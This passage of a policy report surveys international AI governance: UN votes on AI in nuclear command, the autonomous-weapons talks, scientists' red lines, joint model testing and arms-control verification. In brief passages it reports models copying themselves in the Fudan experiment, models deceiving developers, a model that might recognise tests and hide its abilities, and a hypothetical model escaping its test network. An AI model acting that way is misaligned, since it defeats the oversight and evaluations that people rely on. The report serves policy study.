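The UN General Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command and control for the first time in 2025, on a proposal from Mexico. Its text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has no legal force. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems would never start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. Both provisions cover the warning and communications systems that the Lima pledge leaves out.

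The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS points out that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The Assembly also voted that day on two related resolutions, on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the states that opposed or abstained.

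| Nuclear-armed states | AI in nuclear command (118–9–44) | Military AI (167–5–5) | Autonomous weapons (164–6–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain, France | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| China | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained |
| India, Pakistan | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |

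In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, made one objection to the nuclear resolution, that it gave too little weight to the possible benefits of AI. Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves. According to RSIS, China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the text left out dangers beyond command and control and ignored differences in how nuclear states run these systems and how much they disclose about them.

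The objection about benefits has some merit, because the resolution mentions how AI could help verify disarmament but not how it might expose a false alarm. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to the transcript of the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but made a similar criticism. It also thought the text said too little about what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular.

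None of this is a disagreement about the principle of human control. In the same statement, France, Britain and the United States repeated their promise to keep humans in control of every critical nuclear step, which is close to what the Assembly demanded. The resolution's preamble refers to that policy and to the Lima pledge. All five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have affirmed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

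RSIS explains the votes more convincingly. Even a resolution without legal force creates expectations about how nuclear states should behave, and these governments did not want other countries to set those expectations. Mexico and the other sponsors had already softened the text to win their support, but no nuclear state voted for it. Egypt's delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers had still not supported it.

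The American vote against the resolution on military AI in general had even less to do with content. The resolution only called for states to hold three days of talks in Geneva in 2026 and for the UN to summarise them. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. By the autumn of 2025 it had a new president, and its delegation warned that the resolution "risks starting down" a path to centralised control over AI and American soldiers.

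### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The longest-running multilateral talks in this field concern autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Support for new rules on autonomous weapons is wide and has grown. In autumn 2025, 156 states voted for the resolution on these weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted in the same committee for negotiations on an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, cited in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite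 lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva a month later. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements for an instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The delegates finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

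They gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. The Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "Diplomats are very slow," and the Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity.

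Both judgements are fair. The experts now have a mandate to write an instrument, whereas before they could only list what it might contain. But the states that blocked binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028.

The instrument will probably ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross and China both support this approach in outline, but they disagree widely about which weapons to ban. The Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that target people. China's 2022 proposal would ban only weapons that nobody can stop and that kill regardless of circumstances. A compromise could keep both categories but ban almost no weapons.

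In 1995 the parties agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, China and Russia all joined that protocol. Few armies had such lasers in service, so they gave up little by banning them. This is becoming less true of autonomous weapons. Activists say drones that strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, according to WAMC, though armed forces have not yet adopted them widely.

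### Red lines drawn by scientists

Scientists have written more specific texts than governments have, partly because they sign only for themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western researchers. Leading participants include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, the participants called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

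At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the participants agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross. Their statement invoked the scientific cooperation of the Cold War, and the meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences. Some of the red lines could be tested more fully than others.

| Red line | How someone could test it | What would remain disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help | Give the model tools in a closed network and see whether it makes a working copy | Whether one general approval covers months of work by an AI |
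| Unduly increasing its own power and influence | Hardly at all | What "unduly" means |
| Substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction | Compare people with and without the model on harmless substitute tasks | How much help is "substantial" |
| Carrying out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious losses | Set the model against a practice network | How large the loss would be in a real one |
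| Consistently misleading its designers or regulators about the other four | Create situations in which the model would gain by deceiving them | Whether a model that passes is honest or deceives well |

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the Beijing statement's line on copying. They gave tools to two models that anyone could download, one from the American company Meta and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's model produced a working copy in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. This was easier than an escape would be, because the models had been given the task and could reach their own files. The experiment showed that they could copy themselves, but not that they tended to. The Beijing statement rules out the ability itself, so, read literally, two ordinary models had crossed the line within nine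 months. Nothing followed, because the scientists had attached no consequence to crossing it.

The line on deception is the most problematic because the other tests depend on it. A model that could recognise a test and hide its abilities would also appear safe when tested on weapons and cyberattacks.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that states prepare together for AI emergencies. Each state would have a national authority to detect and respond to incidents, and an international body would connect these authorities. Before releasing a model, developers of the most capable models would have to make a convincing case that it would not cross any of the red lines. The scientists also asked for independent research into how to check such claims across borders.

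By the time the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they could cite experiments in which models had deceived their developers. They called for outside evaluation before release, red lines that governments could verify, and, again, an international body to coordinate national safety authorities. The Venice and Shanghai proposals are more useful to a government than the Beijing list because they include steps a minister can take, such as creating a safety authority. The Beijing list includes model behavior, such as seeking power, that a minister cannot prevent by order.

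Xi's public letter praising Yao in June 2024 at least partly answers Evangelista's question about whether Chinese scientists have the access that Soviet scientists had. The letter shows that Xi values Yao, but not whether he listens to him on red lines.

Governments have also started to collect scientific advice through the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a 40-member scientific panel on the effects and risks of AI, over strong objections from the United States, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel may give countries a common account of the evidence, but it lacks the support of the country with most of the leading AI companies.

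### Testing models together

The most practical multilateral work takes place among the government institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States set up the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 those institutes formed an international network with their counterparts in Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement and evaluation.

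One of their joint exercises, which Singapore led and published in 2025, looked at whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. It went roughly as follows:

1. The institutes chose two models that all of them could run and five kinds of problem, including violent crime, privacy and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.
2. They translated the test questions into ten languages, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts.
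3. They put the questions to both models under the same conditions.
4. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the language graded them too.
5. The institutes compared the grades, looked into the disagreements and published what they had learned about the method.

The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader's reliability also varied by language. An institute that tested only in English, or relied entirely on AI grading, could therefore pass a model that gives dangerous answers in other languages.

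Even experienced testers can get different results for the same model. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. The Americans gave it 40 hacking challenges, and it solved 45 per cent of them, against 35 per cent for the best model they compared it with. The British used a partly different set of 47 challenges. O1 solved 36 per cent of the apprentice-level ones, against 46 per cent for the best comparison model. Allies could resolve such a disagreement by comparing their challenges, but rivals would each suspect the other of choosing the test to suit the result.

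China's absence matters most here, because members can download and test most Chinese models without permission but have no test method that Beijing accepts. MacCarthy and Schonander call China's exclusion from the network unfortunate. The language exercise included Mandarin and Cantonese but no institute from mainland China. In September 2025 the American institute reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. Chinese engineers had no part in designing that test, and Beijing could easily dismiss it as advertising for American products. Earlier that year, a group of Chinese institutions had formed its own counterpart to the safety institutes, which the network could invite.

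If the two governments wanted to warn each other about models above a certain level of ability, they would first need a test that both trusted. Building one takes a long time but does not require a treaty. Sharing tests of hacking ability with China would carry the risk that RAND described, but the language exercise would have been a safe way to start.

Some diplomats want something much stronger. At a UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026, R. David Edelman heard calls for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He told Brookings that the idea had "great clarity", but he doubted that international organisations could keep up with AI when national governments already struggled to. He also reported that poorer countries felt they were given AI rules they had not helped to write. The network does little to change that, since Kenya is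 its only African member.

### What signatures cost

Among the military texts, detail puts governments off when it would change their behaviour or when a rival has written it. China endorsed the vague call to action in The Hague but not the more specific blueprint in Seoul, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the text in A Coruña. The Political Declaration is the most detailed of the four, yet 58 states signed it, nearly as many as endorsed the call in The Hague. They could sign because it described what the United States and many of its allies already did or intended to do.

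Domestic politics can influence a government's vote more than the text does. The United States, for example, voted differently on nearly the same resolution in 2024 and 2025. Diplomats who soften a draft to win over such a government may give up important provisions and still not get its signature, as happened to Mexico with the nuclear powers.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to what a text can achieve. Negotiations on autonomous weapons won 163 votes, but not those of several states that make the most advanced ones. Only 28 countries signed the declaration at Bletchley, but they included both leading AI powers, and the meeting led to further summits and helped start the testing work. For the dangers that the United States and China pose to each other, a text with little detail that both sign is a better starting point than a detailed one signed by 58 others, provided somebody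 then adds the detail.

Supporters of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could also go ahead without the major powers. Campaigners and willing governments did this with landmines in 1997, after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. More than 160 states joined the resulting ban, which made landmines disreputable even in some countries that stayed out. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they did not want to face a neighbour that could use mines when they could not. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put them in the same position.

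## Research on which agreements rivals could keep, 2020 to 2025

The countries that left the landmine ban feared a neighbour that had never signed it. When two rivals both sign an agreement, each still fears that the other will break it in secret. Inspection can remove that fear, but each side then fears what inspectors will learn beyond whether it is complying.

### Why inspection can wreck an agreement

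Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, examine why rivals seldom agree to reduce their weapons. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and two rivals could often save money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each side expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a government can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would discover cheating immediately, and neither side would need to trust the other.

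An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees how the base is defended. An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. The "transparency requirement" is that inspection must reveal enough to remove the incentive to cheat. The "security requirement" is that it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain more by using the information in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the rivals cannot make a lasting deal.

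In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. The first state has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here k is the cost of a secret attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that it succeeds within one period. W is the value of the state's position once it has armed, and V is the value if the agreement collapses. S is what both sides save because the agreement spares them an arms race or a war. τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the value of anything that comes later. The left-hand side is the reward the state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the other side finds out, and the right-hand side is the state's expected gain from cheating.

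In the model, better inspection makes cheating less attractive, but it also improves the inspecting side's prospects in a conflict. Above some level of inspection, that side would rather fight or arm, so a deal is possible only if a lower level is enough to deter cheating. If inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, there would be no upper limit, and rivals could make a deal however tempting it was to cheat.

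The trade-off is worse when a weapon is small, quick to make or resembles civilian technology, because inspectors have to look in more places and more closely. It is also worse when the inspected building holds other secrets, or when the inspected government keeps most of its affairs secret.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. Limits on air and land forces would have required inspectors, whom Britain refused to admit, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had found out, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

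Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. The inspectors had good reason to visit that office, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him. Senior American officials took his resistance as proof that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman explain his behaviour convincingly, since nearly all the obstruction happened at sites that mattered for his safety. They go too far in concluding that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off between allowing inspections and protecting Saddam, because a government that already wanted him gone might have invaded regardless of what the inspectors found.

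Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but American officials thought the risk acceptable, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

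### Technology that looks the same in civilian hands

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this trade-off severe. One of their two variables is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on a technology's physical features, how its makers develop it, where armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike.

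"Integration" is how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use a technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspection can reveal. An inspector examining one kind of drone may see other kinds on the same base, and may learn how to defeat any machine that shares its parts.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these variables to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

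| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the fewest obstacles to limits | Warships and aircraft: limits that rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

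Limits on long-range missiles became easier to agree on over time. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed, largely because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

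Coe and Vaynman credit the missile agreements to better spy satellites, while the other study, which Vaynman co-wrote, credits rockets becoming easier to recognise as military or civilian. Both changes happened in the same period, so it is hard to say which mattered more. If satellites made the agreements possible, better sensors might do the same for AI. But sensors may not be enough if the rockets had to become recognisable first, because military and civilian AI show little sign of diverging.

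Arms control for satellites became harder from the 1970s, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and companies were using satellites for more and more purposes. In the late 1970s the superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, all of which failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian, but the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose sensitive information about both military and civilian spacecraft.

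Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Of the five they place there, only biotechnology is subject to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no routine inspections. This pattern rests on few cases, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, knowing which talks had failed. Politics contributed to some of those failures, but they set it aside to isolate the effect of technology. Vaynman's later book examines politics and argues that a change of leaders or unrest at home can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

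### Why AI has the problem twice

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military system may differ from a civilian one only in its source code, which governments do not want to show. AI is also spreading into so many weapons and products that a close inspection of one could expose others. But this prediction goes beyond their evidence, because their list of 24 technologies leaves out those that only improve or support weapons, as most military AI does.

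In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in which outsiders can hardly tell military AI software from civilian software, or a military drone that contains AI from one that does not.

Suppose two countries agree not to let AI choose targets for patrol drones. Inspectors at a naval base with 50 identical drones would have to read the software in each one, and the navy could load a different version after they left. The inspectors would also have to visit companies that use similar recognition software in civilian drones. In the process, they would learn how the navy's drones recognise ships, and therefore how to fool the drones.

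For technologies like this, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities, as Horowitz and Scharre's proposed drone agreement would. The disadvantage is that the other side can respond only after a drone has broken the rule, when it may already have done damage.

### A cap on training runs, with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, two countries agree to cap the size of training runs, the long computations in which developers produce models. The numbers below are invented, and points stand for whatever the governments value.

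A country would gain 45 points from a secret run above the cap if it went undetected. If caught, it would lose 30 points, because its rival would end the agreement and respond. With spies and satellites alone, the rival has a 30 per cent chance of finding out. The expected gain from cheating is therefore 0.7 × 45 − 0.3 × 30 = 22.5 points.

If the chance of detection rises to 60 per cent, the expected gain from cheating (0.4 × 45) and the expected loss (0.6 × 30) are both 18 points. Above that level, the expected loss is greater than the expected gain. The threshold is always the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 45 ÷ 75.

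Inspectors have to enter data centres to reach 60 per cent. There they see the hardware and the security systems, and their government could use this knowledge against the host for a gain of 20 points. Keeping the agreement is worth 35 points to that government, so it has a good reason to keep the agreement, and the host can let the inspectors in.

More inspection can undermine an agreement by exposing too many secrets. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the inspectors might have to read the developer's code and learn secrets worth 60 points. Their government would then do better to take the secrets and drop the agreement. The host can foresee this and would refuse to let them in. If the inspectors learn secrets worth only 35 points at an 80 per cent chance of detection, any chance of detection between 60 and 80 per cent suits both countries.

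If the host instead trained its models at a military site, the same visits would also reveal work on other weapons, and reaching 60 per cent might expose secrets worth 50 points. No level of inspection would then work, even though the host would be no more tempted to cheat. This arithmetic is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, which runs over many periods, but the upper and lower limits work in a similar way.

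### A ban, a cap and a duty to report

The same method can compare the cap with a ban on AI in a weapon and with a duty to report AI incidents. In each case, a country caught breaking the agreement loses 30 points, and the agreement is worth 35 points to the other side. These numbers and the others in the comparison are invented.

| | Ban on AI in a weapon | Cap on large training runs | Duty to report incidents |
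|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from an undetected breach | 90 points | 45 points | 10 points |
| Chance of detection needed | 75% | 60% | 25% |
| Chance of detection without inspectors | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Secrets that inspectors would learn | 80 points | 20 points | None, because nobody inspects |
| Can the agreement last? | No | Yes, with inspectors | Yes, without inspectors |

The ban fails because a hidden breach could win a battle and inspectors can detect one only by reading the weapon's software. The cap is easier to check because other governments can find many of the data centres, though they cannot tell from outside what the chips are computing.

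A government that conceals an incident gains much less. It avoids embarrassment and keeps a weakness secret. If the incident has done harm abroad, such as making a hospital's computers fail, the victims already know that something has happened, and investigators there can trace the cause without entering the other country's laboratories. Reporting an incident also lets a government choose what to disclose, which it could not fully do if it hosted inspectors.

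The result depends on where the harm occurs. Suppose a model breaks out of its test network but engineers stop it before it leaves the company. The rival might have only a 5 per cent chance of learning about it, so a government that stayed silent would gain an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 points. Governments are therefore more likely to comply with a duty to report when it covers incidents whose effects have reached the other country. They might report other incidents voluntarily, for example because they need help or hope for the same openness in return.

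With different numbers, the ban could become workable or the cap unworkable. In most versions, a duty to report would still need the least inspection, because it takes away little that a government wants. For the same reason, it does the least to reduce danger, since each side keeps its weapons and models.

### How inspectors could check large-scale AI

A cap would need inspection methods that states have never used on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, reviews the options. It considers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. The methods therefore suit rules on frontier models much better than a ban on AI in weapons, since a small model is often enough for a narrow military task.

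Inspectors would have to establish four things:

- The developer's models and their outputs really came from the computations it declared.
- The models meet the agreed rules, for example by passing a safety test.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work that broke the rules.
- There are no hidden data centres or large scattered groups of chips that could be used to break the rules.

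Anyone who wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of spotting false records but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre (again, invented numbers), a cheat would build the hidden data centre. Testing the products that a company sells would not be enough, because a government could keep its most dangerous model private, or recognise the test and have the model give harmless answers.

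One proposal is to build monitoring into AI chips. Many chips already have security features that could help, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip is processing it. A chip with suitable features could record its activity, and a trusted computer could compare that record with the developer's declaration without revealing the developer's secrets to inspectors.

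Chip monitoring could leave less room for error than the other methods, but much of what it needs does not exist. Engineers would have to develop secure chip designs that both sides could examine, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Manufacturers would then have to adopt the designs, and data centres might have to replace older chips. Each country would also worry that a foreign supplier had hidden something in the hardware.

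Inspectors could instead attach their own devices. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, and software checks whether the traffic fits the declared work. Both governments would examine the tap beforehand to make sure it did not send secrets to the inspectors' government. Some versions would work with existing chips, while the strongest would require new hardware around the chips. Researchers still have to develop the traffic analysis and either design suitable taps or find existing ones.

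Another method relies on records of computation. The developer would keep its code, its data and earlier versions of the model, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on a small group of computers that both sides guard. If the results match, the record is probably genuine. Power meters in the data centre would show roughly how much computing had been done in total. If the records accounted for only 60 per cent of it, the inspectors would ask about the rest. A developer might prepare false data that passes a partial rerun, so researchers also need tests that detect it.

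People who only walk through a data centre learn much less, because they can count the chips but not see what the chips are computing. They may also notice how the building is protected. Satellite images can help find large sites, but Baker and colleagues regard them only as a supplement.

Whistleblowers could expose violations without new equipment, since a large AI project employs many people who might report one. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts, and national intelligence agencies could look for violations. Such sources proved valuable but unreliable in Iraq. According to Coe and Vaynman, foreign governments learned about much of its biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and it would be weakest in a state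 that punishes disclosure harshly. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect staff from their own governments.

They think the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with fairly little preparation. They expect that cheats could get around the chips, taps and meters until researchers and engineers make substantial progress. How soon that happens will depend on investment, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the equipment. If governments agreed a cap before then, they would have to rely mainly on staff and spies to check it, which would probably not be enough for a limit on something as valuable as a frontier model.

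Verification could also leak trade secrets or concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. Some chips could block forbidden work as well as detect it, and a government that controlled the blocking function could use it against a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Even perfect inspection would prove only that a developer had followed the technical rule, and a model trained below the cap might still help someone make a weapon.

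### The claim that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage. A related text from NIPP, the American policy institute that published their article, adds that China is behind in the most important models and hardware, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. The text compares China's approach with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. It also argues against treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

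In Coe and Vaynman's theory, an agreement can work even with a government that would like to cheat, if inspection is good enough. The German example partly supports this. British and French officials believed that Allied supervision of German disarmament had worked, and the British became worried when the Allies withdrew it in the 1920s.

The point about general-purpose technology is stronger. It is a good argument against a ban on AI in weapons, because inspectors would have nothing obvious to count. It is less persuasive against a cap, because large training runs need physical chips. But Baker and colleagues concede that many tools for checking how a country uses those chips still need to be built or properly tested, so the sceptics are right to doubt a cap that relies on those tools today.

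### Research that rivals could share

Inspection equipment is useful only if both sides trust it, which is a reason to develop it together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine whether this and other joint research would be safe. They consider four risks:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
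- It could help a rival catch up or move ahead.
- It could expose sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by putting a backdoor, or hidden way in, into shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on research infrastructure and model evaluations. They do not advise governments to avoid the harder areas.

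Verification is a promising area for rivals to work on together because it usually confirms something a developer already claims. For example, a method that proves how much computing went into a model does not improve the model. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Joint work on AI verification could still reveal details of each country's hardware, and a partner might insert a backdoor that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying people who find flaws.

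Protocols mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form, so neither side has to reveal much. A standard for AI incidents, for example, would define which incidents require notification and who receives what information. The danger is political, because governments and companies often try to shape standards in their own favour.

Shared infrastructure, such as computers and research software, can serve many purposes. A computer that runs safety experiments can also train a harmful model, and a partner could tamper with the computer. Some tools, including the British and Singaporean software for testing models, carry little risk. Evaluations are more sensitive when they measure whether a model can help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because the testers need knowledge that governments keep secret.

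The study compares the risks of different subjects for agreement but does not try to measure their benefits. A subject can be safe because an agreement on it would achieve little. For example, two governments might spend a year agreeing on the definition of an incident and then never report one.

### When safety research also helps a rival

The second risk on the list underlies the objection, which RAND also raised, that a more reliable model is more useful in a weapon. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, can improve both safety and performance. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. A leading country may therefore prefer to keep even safety methods to itself.

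Bucknall and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the subject. Neither country gains an advantage from writing down together what both already know. A country that is ahead may also benefit from giving knowledge away, as the United States did when it shared locks for nuclear weapons. Shared research software might add little, because much is already available.

Much safety research is already public. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. Refusing official cooperation would not keep published methods from a rival government. It might still protect unpublished work inside companies, so the objection to cooperation is stronger there.

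The objection is strongest for methods that change how a model behaves and weaker for methods that measure computing or describe an incident, though even these need care. Formal verification, for example, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, might reveal properties that the system's developers did not know about. An agreed form for reporting incidents carries much less risk, because neither government would have to show the other a model, a chip or any code.

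## Expert proposals on military incidents and misuse, late 2025 and early 2026

After six years of work on memos, war games and definitions, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published two papers about what their governments could do. Sisson's paper on military AI appeared in late 2025, and Brookings published the other, on misuse by non-state actors, on 29 January 2026. The two papers contain the most concrete lists of measures to come out of the track two talks.

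In each paper an American writes the opening essay, and members of both teams reply under their own names. Neither paper is an agreed text, so officials cannot tell from them which of the published ideas both teams would sign. The Chinese participants respond to the opening essays, but none of them says whether to accept the eight military measures that Colin Kahl lists in his reply.

### A crisis in four phases

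Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought that most discussion of military AI was either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to lead to a decision. Sisson therefore proposed a simple model that divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response.

The initiation is what starts the crisis. It can be a technical failure, such as an error in an AI model, whether or not engineers can find it, or a natural disturbance that distorts a signal. It can also be something a government's forces do with AI, whether they meant to disrupt or destroy something, did so by accident or acted without authority. The action is what the machine visibly does, the effect is the harm, and the response is what the harmed country does next.

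Suppose a surveillance drone patrols disputed waters:

1. **Initiation.** The drone's software learned to recognise missile boats from pictures of them in clear weather. In haze, it mistakes a fishing boat with a row of tall poles for a missile boat.
2. **Action.** The drone reports a missile boat to a patrol ship. The captain cannot see the boat himself, and he opens fire.
3. **Effect.** The boat sinks and 20 fishermen die.
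4. **Response.** The fishermen's government sends warships and drones to drive the patrol ship away. If one of these drones also makes an error, a second crisis begins inside the first.

The fishermen's government sees only the action and its effect, and it has to respond before it knows whether anyone ordered the attack. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua similarly warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent.

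Sisson distinguishes governance, which makes such a crisis less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm if one happens. Better testing in haze might have prevented the error, and a rescue agreement between the two coastguards might have saved some of the fishermen.

### Which danger to deal with first

Two governments cannot address every possible crisis at once, so Sisson offers three ways to rank them. Comparing the fishing boat accident with an AI system that wrongly reports a nuclear attack shows how the three differ. The numbers here are invented.

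The usual method ranks events by multiplying the probability of each by its seriousness. If the drone accident has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a year and would kill 20 people, it scores 2. A false warning that has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would kill 10 million people scores 100, so it comes first. But if its chance is 1 in 10 million, it scores only 1 and the drone accident comes first. Sisson says there is no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities. Sun Chenghao, who also replied to her, agrees that there is too little data on real failures of military AI. With so much uncertainty, a government can choose estimates that produce the order it prefers.

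Ranking risks by the number of foreseeable scenarios avoids the need to estimate probabilities. An analyst might think of 12 ways a drone could mistake a civilian boat for a warship, and four ways AI could cause a false nuclear warning. The drone risk would then rank first, although any one of the four nuclear scenarios could be far worse than all 12 drone scenarios. The count also depends on the analyst, who could treat haze, glare and spray as one scenario or three.

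The remaining method ranks systems by how close they are to deployment. If armed forces already fly the drone and the warning system is ten years away, the drone comes first again. This is the easiest method to apply, but Sun points out that an immature technology may suddenly come into use. He would deal first with systems close to deployment and keep watching the others. Governments could also combine any of the three methods with a judgement of how badly civilians would suffer, which would move the nuclear warning system back up the list.

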